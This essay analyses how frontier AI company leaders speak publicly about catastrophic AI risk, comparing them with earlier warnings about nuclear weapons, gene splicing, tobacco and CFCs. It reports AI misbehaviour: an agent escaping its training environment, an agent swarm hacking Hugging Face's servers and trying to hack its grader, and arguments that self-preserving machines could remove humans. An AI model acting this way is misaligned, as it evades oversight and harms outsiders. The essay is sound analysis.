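# How Frontier AI Company Leaders Speak Publicly About Catastrophic Risk

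## Who speaks, to whom, and the terms they use

The heads of frontier AI companies, which train some of the most capable AI models of the day, have said in public for years that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and they continue to build it. They disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, how likely it is and who should prevent it.

On 30 November 2026, four years to the day after ChatGPT's release, leaders of two frontier AI companies spoke about catastrophic risk within hours of each other. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, announced that his company would delay pretraining its next model (the long, expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities) by at least six weeks. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, chief executive and president of OpenAI, then called for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly all fields. The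 Business Times reported both announcements in one story, *‘Beyond our control’*.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped work. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman ask for limits but also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). On the day of the announcement, Anthropic also disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm relevant to an important family of encryption methods, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after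 an agent escaped its closed training environment, but it lists product releases on 29 September (GPT-6.1 Sol) and 26 October (GPT-6.1 Terra).

These leaders' warnings raise the questions of why they do this work if they believe it could end in disaster, and why they say so if they don't. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, a Fortune article from September 2026, writes that at some point a warning has to lead to a decision about what the company will do differently. Amodei defends the work by arguing that the size of the danger depends on the choices of the people who build AI, and that a leading company with good safety practices pushes its rivals to copy them, which he calls a "race to the top". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is then racing to superintelligence in order to race to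 the top, and draws its rivals into both races. Others explain the warnings less charitably. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September 2026 essay, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic's warnings have brought charges of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to their own advantage.

### The speakers

Altman heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Amodei, a biologist by training, co-founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and runs its successor, Google DeepMind. Shane Legg, his co-founder, is its chief AGI scientist. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind with them and later joined Microsoft to lead its AI division. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 and later founded xAI. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, the owner of Facebook.

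The leaders compete for the same engineers and customers, and some of them do business with each other, so they are not independent witnesses. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Altman agreed and Musk wrote on X that "Dario is right". IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* pointed out that Musk was also renting data-centre capacity to Anthropic on a large scale. That does not make his endorsement insincere, but it is weaker evidence than the same statement from a rival who was selling nothing to Anthropic.

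Jensen Huang is included for a different reason. His company, Nvidia, supplies the chips on which most frontier models run, and he has often played down talk of AI catastrophe. Legislators and investors listen to him as someone who knows the hardware. He also has a commercial stake in the debate, because arguments about how dangerous AI is can affect who may buy Nvidia's chips. On 30 November, for example, Amodei backed three bills to tighten export controls, and one of their measures would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

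Events at Nvidia that same month showed how much can depend on one such person. The board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November and reinstated him on 22 November, and the shares rose by roughly a third in early trading the next day, according to Observer's *Why Nvidia’s Board Reversed Course and Brought Jensen Huang Back as CEO* (2026). Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, told Observer that the episode raised questions about "the outsized influence of individual leaders over the future of AI".

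### The dangers, and the words for them

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of critical systems. One example is an attack that cuts a continent's power and food supplies for months, even if the survivors could rebuild. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects, for example because machines have subjugated it for good. A leader who speaks of catastrophe is not necessarily speaking of extinction, a distinction that headlines often miss.

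ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an explainer from the Associated Press, sorts the usual scenarios for catastrophe into those in which people use AI to do harm and those in which AI escapes human control. Deliberate harm by people is called misuse, and it already happens on a smaller scale. In 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely working for the Chinese state, had used its AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies. The explainer's example of catastrophic misuse is a criminal who creates and spreads a disease that kills most of the world's population.

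Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Nobody has yet seen a full loss of control, so the examples are partly conjecture. Amodei's example starts from a real incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, during a test. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly behaved, could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

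The same event illustrates alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. OpenAI wanted the agents to do the test, but according to Amodei, they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the "grader", the system that marked their performance.

Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. A terrorist could use an AI system that does exactly what its user intends, so aligning AI with its user does not prevent misuse. Altman and Brockman add that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. According to Exame, Anthropic's published safety plan therefore separates the work of protecting models from theft and sabotage, preventing dangerous uses, and getting the model to follow the guidance it received in training.

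On how likely any of this is, the Associated Press found no consensus and no widely accepted estimate.

### Where they speak, and what an untruth costs

Economists call a statement cheap talk if an insincere speaker could make it without losing anything. A costly signal is a statement that an insincere speaker would lose a lot by making, so it is better evidence of what the speaker believes. Much of what company leaders say about catastrophe is cheap talk, but how much an insincere leader would lose depends on where they say it.

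An essay on a leader's own website gives him the most control, because he picks the subject, weighs each word, and isn't interrupted. If a forecast turns out wrong, he loses some reputation, perhaps years later. A promise exposes him more. For example, Amodei gave January as the new start date for pretraining, and at least Anthropic's staff will know whether the company kept to it.

Interviewers choose the questions, so an interview can bring out things that a leader would leave out of an essay. In September, under questioning from Fortune's editor-in-chief, Altman acknowledged that AI could escape human control. But spoken answers are less precise than written ones, and editors cut them. Careless remarks usually cause only brief embarrassment, and a speaker can always say later that he put it badly.

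Social media posts are short, and qualifications are the first thing cut. Altman's post on X about the November essay, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints in full, includes the call for limits and a personal statement: "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more." It omits the sentence about the imperative to continue building. Posts have few consequences for the speaker unless they move a share price. The US Securities and Exchange Commission once sued Musk over a post claiming he had secured funding to take Tesla, his car company, private.

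A witness who knowingly gives false sworn testimony on a point that matters commits perjury and can go to prison. In the United States, lying to a congressional inquiry can be a crime even without an oath. An honest mistake is not perjury, though the witness may have to correct it in public. The threat of prosecution constrains factual claims far more than forecasts. A chief executive who testifies that his company tested a model before release risks prosecution if he knows it did not. If he testifies that he thinks the danger is small, a prosecutor could rarely prove that he thought otherwise.

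Companies that sell shares to the public must file documents describing their business and its risks. Under US law, investors who buy in a public offering can recover losses from the company over a material error or omission in its registration document without proving intent to deceive. Its directors are also liable unless they show that they took reasonable care. This gives lawyers a reason to list every danger they can think of, so an alarming paragraph in a filing is weak evidence that the chief executive is alarmed. It would be more interesting if a company left out a danger that its chief executive discusses freely elsewhere.

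Anthropic came under these rules only recently. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), so the November essay is Amodei's first major one as head of a listed company. Rules against fraud also cover statements outside the filings that investors rely on. Altman told Fortune in September that listing OpenAI that year would be "ill-advised", though private investors can sue for fraud too. On 19 November, California's attorney general subpoenaed Nvidia over whether its chips or confidential information had reached China, and over what it had told investors.

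Leaked emails and emails disclosed in lawsuits are appealing as evidence mainly because their writers were not performing for the public. But the writers were often trying to persuade a partner or backer, and whoever released the emails chose which ones to include. Lying to a colleague carries no special penalty, though writers risk embarrassment if their private words contradict their public ones.

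### Four questions to ask

Whatever the setting, the reader can put the same questions to a statement:

1. What danger does the speaker name?
2. How likely does the speaker think it is?
3. What follows for the company's conduct?
4. Who is listening?

In the statements of 30 November, Amodei names cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control of a model, while Altman and Brockman are concerned with systems too far beyond human understanding for people to control. Both statements are vague about likelihood. Amodei writes that the risks can never be precisely zero but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He does not say how small, and the sentence omits the odds under the wrong choices. Altman and Brockman use only the word "may".

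The answers on conduct differ more. Amodei committed Anthropic to a delay that he called very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. This is arguably a costly signal, although the research that continues will make up part of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 per cent that day, but this is weak evidence that the delay cost its owners nothing, because the shares had fallen the week before and news of the encryption work was also circulating. In its essay, OpenAI asks for a rule that would bind the whole industry. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that the essay leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance,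 and what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Brockman do point to the September pause, which they say came "at a real competitive cost".

The listeners included lawmakers, rivals, Anthropic's new shareholders, and potential recruits. Democrats had just won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, which made safety legislation more likely, and Congress was negotiating over export controls. Both essays include requests to rivals. Both companies need recruits, and Amodei says many people join Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices.

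The next day, Altman spoke to a different audience at a conference held by Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing business that sells OpenAI's models to companies. He said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, and that he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that he promised anyone with a good idea would be able to build "totally astonishing" things. The talk doesn't strictly contradict the essay, since one can want to go faster now and stop at a limit later. But a customer who heard only the talk would have formed a rather different impression of Altman than a senator who read only the essay.

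### What happens to a quotation on its travels

Some of the most quotable phrases in these statements reverse their meaning when taken out of context. Altman and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" if the price were that people could no longer decide their own future. The first half alone reads as a renunciation, but the full sentence sets a condition that they evidently think they can meet. Amodei uses the phrase "grim cosmic dice" in his essay to describe a view of AI risk that he rejects, though a headline could use it to suggest that he is gambling with humanity.

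News reports can also change what was said. The Business Times' story first says that Anthropic delayed the release of a model, then explains further down that it delayed pretraining, a much earlier stage when there is no finished product to withhold. UA.News gives the title of Amodei's essay as "We Must Control the Pace of Advanced AI Development", which is a fair paraphrase but not his words. Accounts of Altman's conference talk also differ in emphasis. Moore (2026), in *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, summed it up as saying that "we might not be ready for what comes next in AI", whereas Business Standard's report is almost entirely about opportunity.

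The date of a statement matters at least as much as its wording. Amodei thinks that slowing AI down "made little sense" when people proposed it in 2023. In his view, the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment, just as experimenting on bacteria would teach them little about human psychology. By September 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal about alignment from the models, and he wanted the time to do that work. Quoting his old and new views without the dates will make him look like a hypocrite or a convert. He may be either, but the quotations alone cannot establish it, because the models he was talking about had changed.

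## Earlier leaders who warned about their own technology

Long before AI companies existed, scientists, officials and executives warned about technologies they had helped create. Only a few of those warnings led to restraint. Whether a warning succeeded depended more on who could enforce a limit, and how much the people bound by it would have to give up, than on how frightening the danger was.

### Nuclear weapons

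In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, wrote a secret report on how their government should reveal it. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, because scientists abroad already understood the basic physics. It also argued that a larger stockpile would not make the country safe, because an enemy who feared being outgunned might strike first. The scientists expected that, without an international agreement, an arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the bomb was first demonstrated, and that other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

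The scientists therefore advised against a surprise attack on Japan. They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations, and to offer to renounce its use under international supervision. They also argued that if international control proved hopeless, America should keep the bomb hidden for as long as possible to lengthen its lead.

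The Franck Report also answered an objection that AI leaders now hear, that it is strange for the people who started a dangerous project to balk at its result. It said the scientists had worked so fast because they feared that Germany would build the bomb and use it without scruple. Germany had surrendered in May 1945, a month before the report was written.

None of the seven owned any part of the bomb or would have lost money from a delay. But they had little power. The government had classified their report, so they could not legally make their argument publicly. An official advisory group, the Interim Committee, had also already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Military censors later inked out parts of the scientists' report.

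In 1946, a board of consultants to the State Department made the next attempt, proposing international control of atomic energy. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, and its physicist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The board also included businessmen, among them Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto, but the government owned the bomb.

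*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed that an international agency own or lease the world's useful supplies of uranium and thorium and own the plants and processes needed to make weapons. This was meant to avoid relying mainly on inspectors. The board that wrote the report admitted that the plan would probably speed up the loss of the American monopoly, but thought the monopoly would disappear anyway.

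Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first and measures to enforce it afterwards. The Americans refused to give up their bombs until controls were in place. Either order required one side to trust the other in the meantime. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side seemed willing to compromise. A Soviet diplomat said privately that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, and the Soviet Union was already working as fast as it could on a bomb. It abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan was dead. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which OpenAI's leaders took as a model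 in 2023, was founded in 1957 and has much weaker powers than the board had proposed.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists had more success in the 1970s with recombinant DNA, molecules made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The alarm began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that the course's instructor immediately worried about public health. Berg later recalled that several scientists feared the bacteria might escape and cause cancer, so his group put off the experiments.

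In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which they asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until the hazards had been evaluated. One kind could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, and the other used animal tumour viruses, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Several of the signers wanted to do such work themselves, so they were giving up time and perhaps the chance to be first in a very competitive field. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

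Seven months later, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed that research should resume under strict guidelines. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

Several things made this pause easier to keep than a nuclear agreement. Few laboratories could yet do the work, and some of their leading scientists had signed the letter. Most of these laboratories relied on the same public funders, so researchers who ignored the consensus risked their grants and reputation. The request also covered only certain experiments, and the planned conference gave people reason to think the wait would be short.

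The scientists behind the moratorium were also closer to commercial interests than the usual story of their selflessness suggests. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped to invent the technique, signed the letter. That November, with the moratorium still in force, Stanford applied for a patent on their methods, and Berg knew of the effort. Boyer's pursuit of commercial uses led to the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Stanford argued that a patent would help it keep the technology safe by controlling how others used it, but Yi finds little evidence that it did. The moratorium held while commercial gene cloning was still a prospect, but in the later race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the safety rules.

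The epidemics that people feared never came, and after two decades and millions of experiments, nobody had documented any harm to public health from the technology. People who think today's AI warnings are overblown can fairly cite this record, though it doesn't show that the pause was foolish. In 1974 nobody could be sure the experiments were safe, and the pause delayed the field by less than a year. Berg doubted in 2008 that such a conference could happen again, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*.

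### A computer scientist asks for relinquishment

Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems when Wired magazine published his warning, *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy (2000) traced his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) might make humans an endangered species. He worried most that the products of these technologies might copy themselves, which a nuclear bomb cannot do. He asked researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, an approach he called "relinquishment".

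Joy had read the history of the atomic scientists and wanted his own profession to think earlier than they had. But he asked for far more than Berg had. His request covered parts of three large fields, had no end date, and went to people who mostly didn't work for him. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. Amodei also argues against stopping AI partly on the grounds that it can't be done. Joy's essay started a lively debate, and research in all three fields continued.

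Joy had little to lose if people acted on his warning, because Sun sold computers and its revenue did not depend on self-copying machines or engineered organisms. This makes him a fairly disinterested source, but it also means he had almost no work of his own to stop.

### Companies that hid or disputed the danger

Owners of dangerous products have usually behaved differently. When research linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton in a New York hotel to plan a response, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. On 4 January 1954, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954) ran as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, with an estimated 43 million readers. It called the link a "theory" that had received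 wide publicity. The companies pledged money for research and promised to put a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" in charge, but Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, from offices one floor below its own. The companies often kept quiet about findings that implicated smoking. They had acted as if they took the risk seriously, so a promise to fund safety research cannot by itself show that a company means it.

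Scholars could compare what Exxon's scientists forecast with what the company told the public. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, recounts that journalists had found memos indicating that Exxon had known since the late 1970s that its products could warm the planet. The three researchers then checked the company's forecasts against the warming that followed. In a 2023 conference abstract of the same name, Rahmstorf and colleagues report that most of the forecasts were accurate and at least as skilful as those of independent academic and government models. Exxon's scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age. In public, however, the company exaggerated the uncertainties and criticised climate models, Supran says in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew*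 (2023).

DuPont's case is less clear-cut but more useful for thinking about AI. The company was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed that they significantly threatened health or the environment. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company meanwhile lobbied Congress to wait two or three years for better science, and warned about the cost to an industry that it said employed more than 200,000 Americans.

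The American market for CFC sprays collapsed anyway and left producers with too many factories and weak profits. By the early 1980s, official estimates of the damage to the ozone layer had fallen, and DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives. Its managers saw little point in developing substitutes that cost more while customers could still buy the old product.

British scientists announced the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In September 1986, DuPont called for worldwide limits on CFC emissions but still denied that current levels posed any immediate hazard. It said that alternatives could be available in volume within roughly five years if there were incentives to produce them. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production. Senators reminded the company's chairman of an old pledge, and in early March 1988 he told them that the science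 didn't justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after an international panel had reported unexpectedly large ozone losses, DuPont announced that it would phase out production entirely. At the time, it was selling about $600 million of CFCs a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

DuPont's executives said they had simply followed the science, and one testified that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe think the commercial decision came earlier, in 1986. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the two main CFCs, and only a few large chemical companies had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay that much until governments restricted CFCs. An international treaty also seemed preferable to stricter American rules, which would not have bound DuPont's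 European rivals. On this account, both DuPont's self-interest and the evidence favored a phase-out by 1988. The phase-out was still real, and it helped persuade governments that a complete ban was feasible. DuPont then fought proposals to ban some of its substitutes, which also damaged ozone, though less than CFCs did.

In March 2019, Facebook's founder made a milder request, which didn't suggest that Facebook might kill anyone. Zuckerberg (2019), in *The internet needs new rules. Let's start in these four areas*, asked governments to regulate harmful content, election integrity, privacy and data portability (users' ability to move their data between services). He argued that people shouldn't have to rely on individual companies to deal with such problems. Meyer (2019), in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet*, noted that the request would have seemed absurd a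 year earlier. Since then, Facebook had faced the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of its users' data for political campaigns, and the European Union's new privacy law had arrived. Regulation was coming anyway, and asking for it gave Zuckerberg some say over its form.

### How AI company heads compare

AI leaders reason much as the atomic scientists did. Both groups have defended their work by arguing that someone worse might develop the technology first, and both have looked to international agreement to contain a race. But Franck and his colleagues could only give advice, while the heads of AI companies can stop at least their own companies' work, so it is fairer to judge them by what they do.

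Anthropic's pretraining delay and the 1974 moratorium were both short and covered only part of the work, but Berg's letter restrained the whole field, while the delay binds only Anthropic. DuPont is the nearest commercial precedent. It was a dominant producer that asked for worldwide limits on its own product and wanted them to bind its rivals. But it was leaving a stagnant business and had a more expensive substitute to sell. The AI companies are asking for limits on the most promising part of a business that is growing very fast, and they have no replacement for superintelligence in development.

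Warnings led to real restraint in two of these cases, gene splicing and CFCs. In both, a few organisations accounted for most of the activity, and an outside body could penalise defectors (public funders for gene splicing, governments for CFCs). Restraint also required little sacrifice from those who accepted it, and some even profited. Strong evidence of danger seems to have mattered less. The pause on recombinant DNA research held although the hazard was conjectural, while efforts to control atomic weapons failed even after Hiroshima had shown what they could do. Frontier AI is fairly concentrated, because few companies can train the most capable models. But restraint would require a large sacrifice from those companies, and no outside body can yet enforce a limit across countries.

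There is no precedent for an owner who warns that his product could cause human extinction while he spends billions to make it more powerful. With most products, admitting danger drives customers away, so the admission is evidence that the speaker means it. A tobacco executive who said in 1954 that cigarettes kill would have had nothing to gain by it. When the head of an AI company says that his future models might overpower humanity, he is also telling investors how capable he expects those models to be, so the admission alone is much weaker evidence that he means it.

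## Warnings from AI founders before 2023

Before they had valuable companies to promote, several founders of today's AI companies said that AI might wipe out humanity. These early statements are better evidence of what the founders believed than most of their later ones, because the founders had less to sell at the time. But the warnings also helped them find colleagues and money, sometimes within months, so what each founder stood to gain at the time still matters.

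### Shane Legg and DeepMind

Legg wrote his warning while finishing a doctorate in Switzerland. In his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), he studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that learns to do as well as possible in almost any setting but needs infinite computing power. Most of the thesis is technical, but in the last chapter he asks whether building intelligent machines is a good idea.

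Legg saw no reason to think the human brain was the most intelligent machine possible, since it runs on about 25 watts and its nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second at best. A machine that surpassed people could design still better machines, a process the mathematician I. J. Good had called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. If anything ever approached absolute power, Legg wrote, "a super intelligent machine would come close". He thought that even a small chance of this in the foreseeable future justified preparing early, because societies settle ethical questions much more slowly than engineers create them. He named Bill Joy as one of the people who had already spoken about the danger.

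Legg had no company in 2008. By his own account, the chapter's subject was almost taboo among researchers, so writing it was more likely to hurt an academic career than to help it. But the chapter did make his own work look important, since he wrote that his theoretical results would matter little if intelligent machines were impossible or very unlikely. He kept raising the question as a researcher at University College London. The outline of a public talk there, listed in Upcoming's *Machine Super Intelligence*, ends with the question of whether building such a machine is a good idea. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

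In an email interview the next year, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. The interviewer asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. Legg replied that extinction would probably happen eventually. He put the chance of it happening within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The interviewer had asked only about badly built AI, so the range is not Legg's estimate of the overall danger.

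Legg was more definite about timing and gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, provided no global catastrophe halted progress. When the interviewer asked whether researchers should first work out how to make AI provably safe, he saw a chicken-and-egg problem, since nobody could make a machine safe without knowing how it would work. Amodei made a similar argument in 2026 when he explained why slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little. Legg also worried that if large companies or governments secretly panicked about AI, they might start an arms race.

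The interview would have been a poor advertisement for DeepMind, because its introduction described Legg by his thesis and never mentioned the company. DeepMind's biggest early backer, the investor Peter Thiel, wasn't attracted by fear of AI either. He supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a history of the two companies' struggle for control. In 2009 Thiel had said he worried less about a robot uprising than about a long wait for the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world. Yet Legg's thesis lists him among the speakers at a 2007 conference organised by the Singularity Institute, a group devoted to AI safety. People who feared advanced AI and people who might fund it went to the same events, because both took the idea seriously when most researchers didn't.

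In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that the deal came with a board to oversee the technology's ethics. If DeepMind's founders insisted on the board, that is stronger evidence of concern than an interview, since a seller who sets conditions may have to accept a lower price. Even with the board, early investors made a return of 5,000 per cent.

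Outsiders have learned little about what the board did. Hassabis said in January 2016 that DeepMind had convened it and that it was "progressing very well". A year later the Guardian asked about it in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, but the company would not say who sat on it or what it discussed. *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*, describes a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, which may have been the board Google promised. It met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, with Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman as guests. Hassabis hoped to manage the risks by gathering the best AI developers in a single team, but his guests went on to back OpenAI, which became DeepMind's main rival, and he felt that they had double-crossed him.

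### Musk summons the demon

Musk had reached a much larger audience by then. In August 2014 he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". When an audience member asked him about AI at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium on 24 October, he guessed that it was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* quotes his most famous line from the same event: "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He compared AI developers to the man in horror stories who wrongly trusts his pentagram and holy water to control the demon.

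The image conveys loss of control vividly, but it doesn't show how a machine would escape or how likely that was. Musk asked only for some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international level, to make sure that people didn't "do something very foolish".

Musk had little to gain from frightening people about AI in 2014, because his investments in AI were small compared with Tesla and SpaceX. He had been an early investor in DeepMind and put money into Vicarious, another AI start-up, that March. Silicon UK reported that he told the symposium he had invested to keep "an eye on what's going on", not for a commercial return. That explanation was convenient for him as an investor, but the oversight he asked for would not have helped Vicarious.

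Musk's concern may have been partly about Google. According to *Book review*, he reacted strongly against the view of Larry Page, Google's co-founder, that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Google by then owned DeepMind. This concern would have given Musk a reason to want a rival laboratory as well as a regulator, and within fourteen months he had helped to start such a laboratory.

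### Altman explains why people should be afraid

Altman was running Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in start-ups, when he took up the subject of AI risk in early 2015. His blog post *Technology predictions* collected confident forecasts that had turned out badly, such as Lord Kelvin's supposed remark that X-rays were a hoax. The last entry was "Superhuman machine intelligence is prima facie ridiculous", which he attributed to "many otherwise smart people" in 2015. He had just published two longer posts disagreeing with that view.

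Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 1* opens with the claim that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He added that people already feared them.

Altman then argued that a machine could be fatal without being evil if people were in the way of its goal. Most goals could make use of resources that humans are using, and a machine trying to preserve itself could clearly benefit from having no humans around. He compared this to washing our hands, which we do because we don't want bacteria to interfere with our plans, not because we wish them ill.

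Altman doubted that developers could avoid giving a machine such a goal. Most machine intelligence works towards a "fitness function", a measure of success that the program is designed to maximise. He expected that someone would eventually tell a program to survive and reproduce. Even if nobody did, survival would be useful for many other goals. He had also learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often maximise their fitness function in ways nobody predicted.

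The rest of the post is mainly about timing. Altman thought superhuman machines were probably still some way off, but he wouldn't rely on that. He wrote that self-improving software might seem to progress slowly and then speed up suddenly, and that human creativity might turn out to need only a few algorithms and a lot of computing power. Since nobody understood human intelligence, researchers might be completely off track or "one algorithm away". He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept that such a machine would be very dangerous but dismiss it as impossible or definitely far off.

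These steps make it plausible that an indifferent machine could kill everyone if it had the power to take what it wanted and nobody could correct it. They don't establish how likely either condition is. Altman gave no figure, but he wrote that surviving the development of such machines "may not be possible".

In part 2 he asked the United States and every other government to regulate. The rules were to cover deliberate misuse as well as accidents, and he proposed that:

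- companies regularly show regulators what their systems could do, without revealing how they worked;
- beyond a certain point, developers work only on computers cut off from networks, let outsiders review parts of the code, and have a person approve each round of self-improvement;
- the first superhuman machine operate under a ban on harming humanity, and be able to detect rival machines but take no action against them;
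- groups that complied receive generous funding, especially for safety research.

He admitted that nobody yet knew how to build a machine that would obey such rules, and he doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors. He wasn't worried that regulation would let another country take the lead, because he thought American companies were too far ahead for "a little bit of regulation" to matter.

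Altman had no AI laboratory in February 2015, and the rules he proposed would have burdened the kind of company he invested in. His acknowledgements also suggest that he had consulted people who needed no persuading. They include Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the renamed Singularity Institute, and Amodei, whom he thanked twice ("especially Dario"). By June, however, Altman was emailing Musk about a project to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Such a laboratory would have qualified for the funding he had asked governments to provide. He may not have had it in mind when he wrote the posts, but only the posts can be treated as an outsider's view.

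### OpenAI and the promise to step aside

Musk and Altman launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit, with themselves as co-chairs. They said they wanted AI to benefit humanity as a whole and to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Distributing it widely addressed concentrated power, which the founders also discussed repeatedly in private emails, but did little about the danger Altman had described in February. Within days, the Slate Star Codex blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) objected that if the main danger is a machine nobody can control, spreading the means to build it makes things worse. The post tells a fable about an atomic bomb that anyone can make and that usually explodes on the workbench. Elites are so afraid of one country monopolising the bomb that they post instructions to every household, and everybody dies within a week.

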